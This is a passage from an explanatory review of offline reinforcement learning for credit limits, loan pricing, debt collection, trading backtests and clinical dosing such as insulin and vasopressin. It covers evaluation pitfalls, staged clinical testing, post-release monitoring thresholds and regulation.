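|---|---|---|---|
| By the formula that the simpler method assumes | 74.5 | 90.7 | 99.8 |
| Price matters more to some applicants than others | 72.6 | 87.2 | 95.2 |
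| By a different formula in each customer segment | 57.4 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| By a formula that changes after training | 88.1 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| By a neural network | 76.9 | 84.0 | 83.1 |

The simpler method outperforms CQL by 8 or 9 points in the first two rows, and CQL is ahead by 1 to 3 points in the others. CQL also changed prices less, which is useful to a lender that doubts its model of demand. When the researchers removed most of CQL's pessimism, its prices moved far from past ones and its performance collapsed.

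None of these results tests the main reason for using reinforcement learning, which is that one decision affects later ones. Each step in the data is a new applicant, and the evaluation sums expected profits calculated separately for each application. Khraishi and Okhrati acknowledge that they did not model how one price affects later applications.

### Raising credit limits in a simulator

Credit limits seem better suited to the method, since a lender reviews them repeatedly for the same customer. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) used data from Rappi, a Latin American app company that also issues a credit card. For each customer, the policy either kept the limit or raised it by a fixed percentage.

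The team used the records of 12,258 customers, which included 3,290 limit increases, to build a simulator that predicts a customer's average balance over the next three months with and without an increase. They then used an algorithm called Double Q-learning to train a policy by trial and error on 11,101 simulated customers. The policy raised the limit for 19 percent of them and earned more simulated profit than several alternatives, including random increases, increases for everyone, increases for those with high credit scores, and an imitation of Rappi's own decisions.

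The simulator was not very accurate, with errors on test customers that added up to 54 percent of their total balances. It also fixes each customer's chance of default before the decision, so a higher limit can increase the loss from a default but not its probability. In the invented portfolio above, that assumption would hide all the harm from raising limits. Since the simulator learned from Rappi's choices of whose limit to raise, its predictions could be confounded too.

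The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, which is to run the simulator with and without the increase for each customer and raise the limit whenever the increase yields more profit. This rule is optimal in the simulator because the reward for raising a limit is that difference in profit, it doesn't depend on earlier decisions, and each customer gets only one decision per episode. The rule requires no reinforcement learning, and double Q-learning could at most match it. Double Q-learning beat the other policies because it had learned from the simulator that scored them all, while most of the others were simple rules that didn't use it.

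Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, compare learned policies with a strong conventional method. They work for Advanzia, a bank in Luxembourg, and simulated 24 months of card use by German customers with weak credit histories. Conventional optimisation earned 458,000 euros, compared with 349,000 and 312,000 for two reinforcement learning agents. The optimiser had access to the simulator's formulas, so its result is closer to an upper limit than to what a bank could achieve. The paper's conclusion credits the best agent with over 380,000 euros and more than 85 percent of the optimum, but its results section gives 349,000 euros, which is 76 percent.

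A cautious lender would worry about all three policies. Customers started with limits of 100 to 500 euros. After two years, the average limit was about 8,400 euros under one agent, 8,800 under the other, and 10,000, the maximum allowed, under the optimiser. As in the Rappi study, raising a limit doesn't make a simulated customer more likely to default, so little stops the policies from lending more. The agents also learned by interacting with the simulator rather than from a fixed set of records, so the results provide no direct evidence about offline learning.

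Credit limits can be tested in real trials. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues cite one at a Turkish bank, which randomly chose some preapproved customers for a large increase. Borrowing rose by 0.11 lira in the first quarter for each extra lira of credit. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Causal Learning* (2024), a later proposal that Alfonso-Sánchez also worked on, drops reinforcement learning and estimates the effect of different increases on each customer. This method fits the Rappi problem better because the decisions there were never truly sequential.

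### Debt collection with known answers

When researchers have only a lender's records, they can't check whether an estimate of a new policy's value is right. In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) built a debt-collection simulator so they could run each policy and compare the result with the estimate. Each simulated world has a million loans. At each decision, the collector can do nothing, send a text or app message, phone, or visit the borrower, and can offer a discount for settling the debt.

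In some versions, hidden factors such as a borrower's difficulty in paying also influence the collector's choice, so the hardest cases get the most contact. Estimates from those records undervalued a policy of visiting borrowers by about a fifth, because past visits had gone to people who were unlikely to pay. Confidence intervals from a doubly robust method usually contained the true value when the hidden factors didn't influence the choice, but mostly missed it when they did.

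Several of the simpler estimators agreed closely on the wrong value. Prado and colleagues explain that this agreement follows algebraically from the estimators' use of the same coarse groups of borrowers. Agreement between estimators is therefore not reassuring when they share a flaw, although disagreement is still a warning, as the stroke and sepsis studies showed.

The simulated lender also made some decisions at random, typically 8 percent of them. Estimates from those decisions alone avoided the large error, but their intervals were about three times as wide, often too wide to show which policy was best. A lender can get trustworthy data by randomizing some decisions, but may need a lot of it.

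The definition of reward mattered just as much. The visiting policy ranked last on the main score, which is any debt recovered over nine months minus the first discount offered, even if the borrower settled under a later offer. It ranked first on cash received, which ignores the cost of the visits. The simulator's settings don't come from any real lender, so the size of these errors may differ in practice.

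### Replaying the market

Someone who buys 100 shares in a large company barely moves the price, so the recorded prices show almost exactly what would have happened if that person had bought, sold or waited. A computer can *replay* those prices to calculate the profit from each choice. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Speculative Trading under Exploratory Framework* (2026) learns this way, taking recorded price paths as given and simulating only the trader's actions.

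Replaying past market data avoids two of the problems that lenders face. Trades that nobody made still have visible outcomes, and a past trader's private reasons don't matter if the price would have been the same anyway. For example, *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* records what the market did after an algorithm rejected trades on decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges. The paper states that this record doesn't show exactly what would have happened if the trades had gone ahead.

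The difference matters for large orders because of *market impact*, the price change a trade itself causes. Suppose a fund must sell 200,000 shares within three hours, and the recorded hourly prices are 100, 101 and 102 euros. In a replay, the best plan is to sell everything in the third hour for 20.4 million euros. But if every 50,000 shares sold in an hour lower that hour's price by 1 euro, the fund would get only 98 euros a share, or 19.6 million. Selling a third of the shares each hour would bring in about 19.9 million. An order of 100 shares would lower the price by only a fifth of a cent, so the replay would be accurate.

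The fund's own past orders can also distort the records. If its selling pushed the price from 100 to 98, a replay will show the same fall whenever the fund sells, so selling earlier looks like a way to avoid it. The fund could try to estimate its impact from past orders, but the estimate would again be confounded. Traders sell faster when they expect the price to drop, so fast selling will look more damaging than it is.

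Logs of past orders must also cover the strategies a learner is considering. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) describes the danger of poor coverage for portfolios, which is the same extrapolation error that affects drug doses. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) includes a test in which an algorithm gradually converts a holding from one currency into another. The policy that produced the data held rather than sold 80 percent of the time. It would sell at all ten steps only about once in ten million runs, so the data contain almost no complete examples of steady selling, one of the simplest and safest strategies.

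### Errors in a backtest

A *backtest* replays historical data to measure how a strategy would have performed. Even for a small trader, several common mistakes can make a worthless strategy look profitable.

Trading costs are the simplest problem. If a strategy makes one trade a day for 250 days and gains 0.06 percent on each before costs, it appears to earn about 15 percent a year. If each trade costs 0.07 percent in fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, the strategy loses about 2.5 percent. Reinforcement learning makes this worse when the reward leaves out costs, because training then does nothing to discourage trades with tiny gains.

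*Look-ahead bias* occurs when the state contains information that was not yet available when the decision was made. For example, a strategy may use the day's closing price to decide on a trade at noon, or use company accounts on the date they refer to, weeks before they are published. The four-hour sepsis windows described earlier contained the same error.

*Survivorship bias* comes from using only companies that still exist. Suppose that, out of 100 companies, 90 gain 8 percent in a year and 10 go bankrupt, leaving their shares worthless. The average return across all 100 is −2.8 percent, but the average across the surviving companies is 8 percent. A policy trained only on the survivors would learn that it is safe to buy shares after a steep fall, because every company in its data survived.

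A backtest can avoid all these mistakes and still mislead because markets change. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) compares methods on a simulated asset whose price always tends to return to 1.0. If the price falls to 0.5, the expected price one unit of time later is about 0.93, so buying is an excellent decision. But if a real asset fell to 0.5 because its long-term value had dropped to 0.5, a policy trained in this simulation would still buy, even though the expected gain would be zero.

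Traders call a period with its own pattern of prices a *regime*. Testing on later data helps only if the later data include a different regime. Bousoulas and Grassitelli trained their credit agents on early months and tested them on later ones, but the same simulator generated the data for every month. They list tests in an economic downturn as future work.

### The best of many worthless strategies

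*Backtest overfitting* is the selection of a strategy that did well by luck. David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and colleagues have studied it using the *Sharpe ratio*, a strategy's average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Many investors consider an annual ratio of 1 good.

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over *T* years varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√*T*. If someone tests *N* independent worthless strategies, the best measured ratio is on average about:

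$$\frac{0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{2.718\,N}\right)}{\sqrt T}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 100 strategies and five years of data, the formula gives (0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68)/2.24, or about 1.1.

| Worthless strategies tested | Best ratio over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
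|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If 100 worthless strategies are tested on five years of data, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one will have a measured Sharpe ratio above 1. The backtest would need about 26 years of data to bring the average best ratio down to 0.5. The expected ratio of the best-scoring strategy on new data is zero.

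A reinforcement learning project can easily reach 100 attempts by testing every combination of five strengths of pessimism, four reward designs and five random seeds. Policies trained on the same prices are usually similar, so they count as fewer than 100 independent strategies, but nobody knows exactly how many fewer. A ratio of 1.1 could be promising if it came from the only attempt but worthless if it was the best of 100, so anyone judging a backtest should ask how many versions the developers tested on the same period, including those they discarded.

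### Crashes and simple baselines

A fair test of a trading policy would train it only on earlier data, freeze it, and run it once on a later period that includes a crash. It would subtract realistic costs and compare the result with simple alternatives, such as holding the whole market or dividing the money equally between assets. A test that leaves out the crash can be badly misleading. Suppose a strategy gains 1 percent a month for 59 months and loses 60 percent in the next. A backtest that ends just before the crash shows a gain of 80 percent, but by the end of the following month the investor has lost 28 percent of the original money.

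Past data also help least with crashes. US share prices never fell by more than about 20 percent between 2010 and 2019, then fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020. A policy trained on that decade would have had about 2,500 trading days to learn from but no example of such a fall. Pessimism could make it avoid unfamiliar positions, but a portfolio that was familiar and safe in 2019 could still lose heavily in 2020. Results from simulated assets can't replace the missing examples, because the simulator's designer decides what a crash looks like and how prices recover.

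### What deployed systems have shown

Some organizations have used these methods in practice, not only in backtests and simulations. Khraishi and Okhrati describe a system at the US bank Bank One that chose credit-line increases and interest-rate cuts, using a model of how customers' accounts change over time. Its developers estimated that the system raised annual profit by about 5 percent, or $75 million. New York State's tax department used a form of offline reinforcement learning to manage debt collection, with expected savings of $100 million over three years. Prado and colleagues mention a financial institution that uses learned policies to set discounts for people in debt.

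These examples show that institutions can put such policies into practice, but the figures are estimates of the institutions' own gains and don't measure harm to customers or taxpayers. Famous trading disasters don't show how much harm these policies cause either. Knight Capital, for example, lost more than $400 million in 2012 after an error in installing order-handling software, but that software had not learned a policy from past cases.

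Harm to borrowers is especially easy to miss because the reward is usually the lender's profit. In the Rappi study, the policy favoured customers who were paying off at least 90 percent of their balance. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues suggest this is because a higher limit might lead these customers to spend more and start paying interest if they could no longer clear the balance. That interest would increase the reward, even if the customer had been managing well before and was now in debt.

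## Testing a system with people and monitoring it in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from old records and simulators, as it does in the wider literature. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. In 45 of them, researchers judged the policy only on past data. Two teams used a simulated environment, and three tested the policy in people, on new cases as they arrived.

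Zhao describes the route from records to routine care as an *evidence ladder* with six rungs. The first four are formulating the decision problem, checking whether the data can support a comparison, estimating the policy's value, and stress-testing it. A team can do these without involving patients. The fifth is a prospective study, and the sixth is monitoring after release. A higher rung doesn't make up for skipping a lower one, because a trial of a badly formulated policy exposes patients to errors that the team could have found in the records.

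Zhao wants every study to name the highest stage it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for clinical validation. OVISS and VentPilot, for example, have reached external validation, which means testing on records from other hospitals. More immediate and irreversible actions should also require more evidence.

### From silent running to wider use

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
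|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system computes advice on new cases, but nobody sees it | Whether data arrive in time, and how often advice is unsafe or missing | Benefit, and how staff react |
| Advice shown to experts | Specialists judge the advice on past or invented cases | Whether it looks reasonable, and whether doctors catch bad advice | Any effect on patients |
| Small supervised trial | Doctors may follow the advice under close watch | Practical problems and common harms | Rare harms, and benefit if there is no comparison group |
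| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards get the advice | The average effect of offering it | Rare harms, and effects in other places or later years |
| Staged release | One ward, or a small share of loans, at a time | Problems that appear only at scale | Slow changes in staff and data |

Silent running is inexpensive and finds faults that don't show up in old records, such as laboratory results that reach the live system too late to use. It also gives a rough limit on the rate of dangerous advice. If 3,000 recommendations in a row contain none, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, since the 95 percent upper limit after *n* cases without dangerous advice is about 3/*n*. This assumes independent cases, so 3,000 recommendations for 100 patients provide weaker evidence. But comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with the hidden advice to those whose doctors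 didn't is concordance analysis on newer data, with the same biases.

A randomised trial measures the effect of offering the system's advice to doctors. They may follow the advice, change it, delay acting on it or ignore it, so Zhao treats the doctor and the system together as the policy under test. Suppose the advice would save lives if doctors always followed it, but they follow it only when it matches what they had already planned. The trial will find no benefit, which is the correct result for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

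Such trials often need to be large. Lee and colleagues estimated that their diuretic policy would reduce mortality from 6.2 to 5.7 percent. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would need about 35,000 patients in each group. Detecting the fall from 41 to 36 percent implied by the OVISS odds ratio would require only about 1,500 per group. If the same doctors treat some patients with the advice and others without it, what they learn from the first group may also change how they treat the second. Randomising whole wards avoids this but requires even more patients.

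### Insulin advice in Shanghai

Insulin dosing is much easier to test than sepsis treatment because blood sugar responds within hours and staff measure it several times a day. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe moving a system called RL-DITR in stages from patient records to testing with patients. They used data on 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to build a model that predicts a patient's glucose. They then trained a dosing policy against that model, while also training the policy to stay close to doctors' doses.

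On past records, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average, and the paper presents this small error as good performance. A perfect copy of the doctors would have an error of zero, so the figure measures how closely their dosing was imitated and can't show that the policy improves on it.

The next comparison measured doses for 40 patients against those of an expert panel. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. In a separate set of cases from another hospital, experts who didn't know the source of each plan preferred the system's to the treating doctor's about 64 percent of the time.

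Wang and colleagues then installed the system in the hospital and asked endocrinologists to judge its advice for 20 patients at the bedside. At a second review at least two weeks later, the doctors adopted 77.5 percent of the regimens, many more than at the first. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, and it may be, but nobody had planted bad advice among the regimens, so the exercise couldn't show whether the doctors' trust was justified or they had become complacent.

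Finally, 16 inpatients received five days of treatment guided by the system, and doctors adopted 90.2 percent of its recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24. The share of time in the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L) rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent, while the share below it barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar that requires treatment.

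The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the system. The patients had been admitted to hospital to get their poorly controlled diabetes under control, and their glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care too.

A trial of 16 patients also provides very little evidence about rare harm. If the system caused severe hypoglycaemia in 5 percent of patients, there would still be a 44 percent chance of seeing no cases in a trial of this size. With no cases in 16 patients, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is 17 percent. Doctors also declined about a tenth of the recommendations, which may have included the most dangerous ones, so the result applies to the system under doctors' supervision. Wang and colleagues reasonably present the trial as a basis for a larger one.

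### A randomised trial of a different algorithm

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by an overlapping team. The trial randomised 149 inpatients at three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses from either the iNCDSS system or senior endocrinologists. Over five days, patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6 percent in the endocrinologist group.

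The trial was designed to show that the system was less than 6 percentage points worse than the specialists. The system did 2.7 points better, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0, which is well within that limit. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. With 75 patients in the iNCDSS group, the upper limit on that risk is about 4 percent, which is much lower than 17 percent but still too high to ignore for a drug that millions of people take.

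However, iNCDSS doesn't use reinforcement learning. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, the system's developers used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to mimic the doses that senior endocrinologists choose. This is much closer to behavioural cloning. The trial is good evidence that a system trained to imitate good doctors can do about as well as good doctors. Such a system could be valuable on wards without a specialist, although the trial included no such wards. The trial provides no evidence that a policy trained to maximise a reward can do better than the doctors in its data.

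Readers of reviews can easily miss this distinction. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review of randomised trials, includes Ying's trial alongside automated insulin pumps and neural networks, and warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different kinds of computation. Readers of a positive trial therefore need to know which algorithm the patients received.

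### Judging insulin doses with hindsight

GLUCOSE is an offline reinforcement learning system for insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. Its developers have compared it with clinicians but have not used it to treat anyone. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained 200 versions on 5,228 patients and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit in a test set of 920. Using fitted Q-evaluation, they estimated its advantage over the clinicians at 1.29 points of reward in that test set, but only 0.39 among 649 patients from other hospitals. Some of this drop is expected because they chose the best of 200 versions on the same test data that gave the higher estimate.

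Two senior endocrinologists wrote hourly doses for 20 patients, and the average of their doses was the reference for comparing GLUCOSE with the treating clinicians. In the ten patients from the first database, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the reference by an average of 0.90 units and the clinicians' doses by 1.97. In the ten patients from elsewhere, the average differences were 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for the clinicians.

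The endocrinologists could see the whole record, including the doses given and the glucose readings that followed. If a patient's glucose had dropped too far after 5 units, an endocrinologist would naturally write a smaller dose. The reference doses therefore differ from the treating clinicians' doses wherever those turned out badly. This makes the clinicians, who had to decide without knowing the result, look worse than they should.

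Six other clinicians then dosed the same patients, also with hindsight, while GLUCOSE was given only the current state. Senior intensivists came closer to the reference than GLUCOSE did (0.82 units in the first group and 1.58 in the second), and junior doctors and nurse practitioners were further from it than GLUCOSE. None of these differences was statistically significant. Two other senior intensivists, who didn't know where each set of doses came from, rated GLUCOSE as good as or better than all the human plans on safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

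This is encouraging, particularly because GLUCOSE had less information. But average error counts 2 units too many the same as 2 units too few, although an overdose at a glucose of 75 mg/dL is far more dangerous than a small underdose at 200. Only about 7 or 8 percent of patients in the databases ever had low glucose, so a random sample of 20 would include one or two. Experts rating so few patients can reject a plainly bad policy, but they can't establish that a policy is safe.

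Cases where the system and clinicians disagreed might be more useful than the averages. In the 10% of cases where GLUCOSE differed most from the clinicians in the first database, mean glucose was 142 mg/dL, and clinicians gave 5.9 units of insulin where the system advised 1.8. Either the clinicians were overtreating a nearly normal value, or they knew that it was about to rise. Asking them about these cases before a trial would take little effort.

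### Plans to test vasopressin timing

HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported in December 2025 that researchers plan to put the OVISS model into clinical use and then expand it nationally through a clinical AI platform. If hospitals introduce it without randomisation, doctors will still decide who gets early vasopressin, so the new data will be confounded too. Randomly choosing which wards use the model first would cost little more and would show whether using it improves patient outcomes.

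Two other trials are testing when to start vasopressin, without using the learned rule. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* compares a lower and a higher threshold for adding the drug. It randomises clusters of patients, which later switch strategies. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants, a primary completion date of July 31, 2026, and a lower threshold of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute. That threshold starts vasopressin earlier than the OVISS rule, which typically starts it at 0.20.

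If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support early vasopressin in general, but OVISS will then have to do better than a simple fixed rule. A trial with three groups (usual care, a fixed early threshold and the learned rule) would show whether early vasopressin helps and whether the learned rule improves on the fixed threshold.

The Cleveland Clinic plans to enrol 300 patients in a pilot that shows how to run such a trial with little extra work. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, decision-support software in the hospital's electronic record randomises patients to early or standard timing. The same software could deliver a learned rule to one group.

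### Whether doctors catch unsafe advice

Many developers rely on the doctor to reject bad recommendations. Festor and colleagues tested whether doctors do so in a simulated ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin, working monitors, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of the 38 doctors saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation, and prescribed again. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

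The doctors then said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92 percent for the unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have caught the error.

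The retrained AI Clinician gave dangerous advice at about one decision point in 52, or 100 times in 5,200 decisions. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would stop 83 of those 100 recommendations and let 17 through. They would also stop 1,479 of the other 5,100. Because dangerous advice is so rare, about 95 percent of their interventions would be against advice that wasn't dangerous.

Doctors who keep overruling harmless advice may start to pay less attention, or may stop using the system. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doctors knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and they had about seven minutes per patient with no competing demands. Festor and colleagues also say that their definition of unsafe was conservative, which could overstate how often doctors would stop bad advice. On a busy night shift, with subtler errors, doctors would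 probably stop fewer than 83 percent of unsafe recommendations.

A recommendation can still influence doctors who stop it. Doctors changed their prescription in 46 percent of cases after seeing the advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute after safe advice but 0.08 after unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors would normally choose. In the usual sepsis table, the second dose level starts at 0.08. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 mL an hour) than after safe advice (80 mL an hour). The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a hospital that gives the system to junior staff needs a senior doctor available.

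Pressure from a colleague can also lead a doctor to accept unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe recommendation. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice.

### Whether explanations help

The screen in the simulation always showed four explanations beside the advice: how much better its Q-value was than the alternatives', the predicted change in mortality, the most important measurements, and the most influential past patients. In theory, a doctor who sees a strange dose can use the explanations to find the fault.

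In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 doctors looked, apparently in the same experiment, so this isn't independent confirmation. The doctors looked at the advice screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times compared with 704), and almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The doctors also didn't look longest at the explanations they later rated most useful.

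No doctor saw the advice without explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether explanations changed any decisions. A study listed on Syfrah, a website for registered studies, is a more direct test that uses 40 diabetes cases from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Eight doctors choose insulin doses with no AI, with AI advice, with explained advice, and with faulty explained advice. None of them gets faulty advice without an explanation, so the study can measure how often doctors follow such advice when it is explained, but not whether the explanation made them more or less likely to follow it.

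A hospital can test more cheaply how well its own staff would spot bad recommendations. It can take the worst ones its system produced during silent running, mix them with ordinary ones, and show them to the doctors who will use the system. If the doctors miss many of the bad ones, the hospital should add a hard exclusion or narrow the system's use, because a training session can't be relied on to fix the problem.

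### What changes after release

Once doctors follow the system's advice, that advice influences the new data. Suppose treatment A saves 70 percent of patients and treatment B saves 80 percent, but the old records contain 1,000 patients on A and only 20 on B, of whom 13 survived. (By chance, 13 or fewer of 20 patients on B would survive about 9 percent of the time.) The learner estimates B's survival rate at 65 percent and recommends A.

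If everyone follows that advice, the next year adds 2,000 patients on A and none on B. Retraining again gives an estimate of 70 percent saved for A, with a narrower interval, and leaves B at 65 percent. The system now has three times as much data but still wrongly ranks A above B. When the system overrates a treatment, people use it and the new results correct the estimate. The errors that persist are therefore low estimates for good treatments that nobody uses any more.

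Overrides distort the records in another way. Suppose the advice has no effect on deaths, and doctors override it for the 20 percent of patients who worry them. If 30 percent of those patients die and 10 percent of the others do, following the advice would appear on a dashboard to cut deaths by two thirds. A policy retrained on these records would learn the same false effect.

A system that imitates doctors can end up learning from its own recommendations if it is retrained on records made while it was in use. In Ying's trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. If a hospital retrained iNCDSS on records like those, 98.9 percent of the "expert" doses would be the system's own. It would then agree almost perfectly with the experts, regardless of how its doses affected patients.

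Doctors also change as they learn what the system usually advises. They may order tests or write notes with that advice in mind, which changes the data the system receives. New staff may never have dosed patients without it. Patients, drugs and guidelines also change for unrelated reasons. Zhao points out that the further a policy departs from past practice, the less useful earlier evaluations are for predicting how it will perform.

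Zhao also describes a feedback loop that affects services and loans as much as treatment. If a system gives one group less help, the records will show less benefit in that group, which then seems to justify giving the group less help. Similarly, a lender can't tell from its records which refusals were mistakes, because a refused loan leaves no repayment record.

Two practices protect the data. Doctors can record the dose they would give before they see the advice, as they did in the Imperial experiment. This preserves some record of their independent judgement and shows how much the advice changes their decisions. Hospitals and lenders can also keep randomising a small share of decisions where clinicians consider both options reasonable or the lender can afford the loss. In the example above, 200 patients randomised to B would probably have exposed the mistake within a year.

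### What to watch and when to stop

Zhao recommends monitoring the system's recommended actions, outcomes overall and in subgroups, uncertainty, overrides, and data quality. Large changes should lead to a review, a return to the previous version, or a new prospective test. The following table turns these recommendations into rules with example thresholds. Each hospital or lender should set its own thresholds using data from the silent run.

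| Measure | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or mislabelled inputs | A data feed fails, or the missing share doubles | Suspend advice that depends on it |
| Advice that breaks a hard exclusion | One case reaches a doctor's screen | Switch the system off and find the cause |
| Mix of recommended actions | A dose or refusal becomes much more common than in the silent run | Review a sample of cases that week |
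| Cases with too few similar past patients | The share rises above its silent-run level | Widen abstention and look for a change in patients |
| Overrides, by ward and seniority | A sharp rise, or a fall to almost none | Ask staff why, and repeat the unsafe-advice test |
| Serious harms, by subgroup | The count reaches a limit set in advance | Pause and hold an independent review |

A fall in overrides deserves as much attention as a rise, since it can mean that staff have stopped checking.

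The hospital can base its limit on serious harms on their rate under ordinary care. Suppose that rate is one case of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patients. The hospital might pause the system if there are four cases among the first 100 patients, or seven among the first 300. If the system is no worse than ordinary care, the chance of a needless pause at either check is at most about 5 percent. If it triples the risk, the chance of reaching the limit is about 79 percent at the second check but only 35 percent at the first, so fewer than four cases among the first 100 patients is weak evidence that the system is safe.

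The iNCDSS trial protocol sets rules for when to review or withdraw individual patients. If a patient's glucose reading is above 20.0 or below 3.0 mmol/L, two chief physicians who are independent of both treatment groups review the case. If they would have recommended the same dose, the patient continues. If not, the patient leaves the study and doctors take over. Ketoacidosis or a coma ends participation immediately, and staff must report serious events within 24 hours.

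Those triggers are clear enough for a nurse to apply at night. But the system was built to copy senior endocrinologists, so its agreement with two senior endocrinologists is weak evidence that the dose was right. The protocol also lets the committee suspend the whole trial but does not specify how many events should lead to a suspension, and that number is much easier to choose before anyone has a reason to argue about it.

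Lenders need tighter limits at the start because they learn about defaults late. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and defaults take six months to show, it will have made 6,000 loans before it learns that the policy is bad, and switching the policy off won't undo them. The lender can limit its losses by capping the total amount lent under a new policy until the first loans mature. It can also watch for early missed payments, as long as someone checks that they predict eventual defaults as well under the new policy as they did under the old one.

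Whoever can switch the system off should be reachable at any hour, and staff need to practise working without it. A retrained version needs a silent run and a new audit before it replaces the old one.

### Legal duties

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional's decision and let that person independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. This condition is hard to meet when the basis is a neural network's Q-values and the patient is in shock. For similar reasons, the Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. The agency's January 2026 revision was more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation. Manufacturers of regulated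 devices can also ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes in advance, which matters for any system that developers intend to retrain.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, high-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment and systems that judge people's creditworthiness. Their providers must manage risks, check training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after sale. The original text applied these duties to credit systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone planning a release will need to check the amended text.

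The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the main expectations for model risk at US banks in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. It calls for validation by people independent of the developers, ongoing monitoring, and comparison of a model's forecasts with actual outcomes. A profit estimate from the simulator used to train the policy, like those in several of the credit-limit studies, would be a poor substitute for comparison with actual outcomes. Regulators update such guidance, so a bank should confirm which version its examiners apply before using a learned policy.
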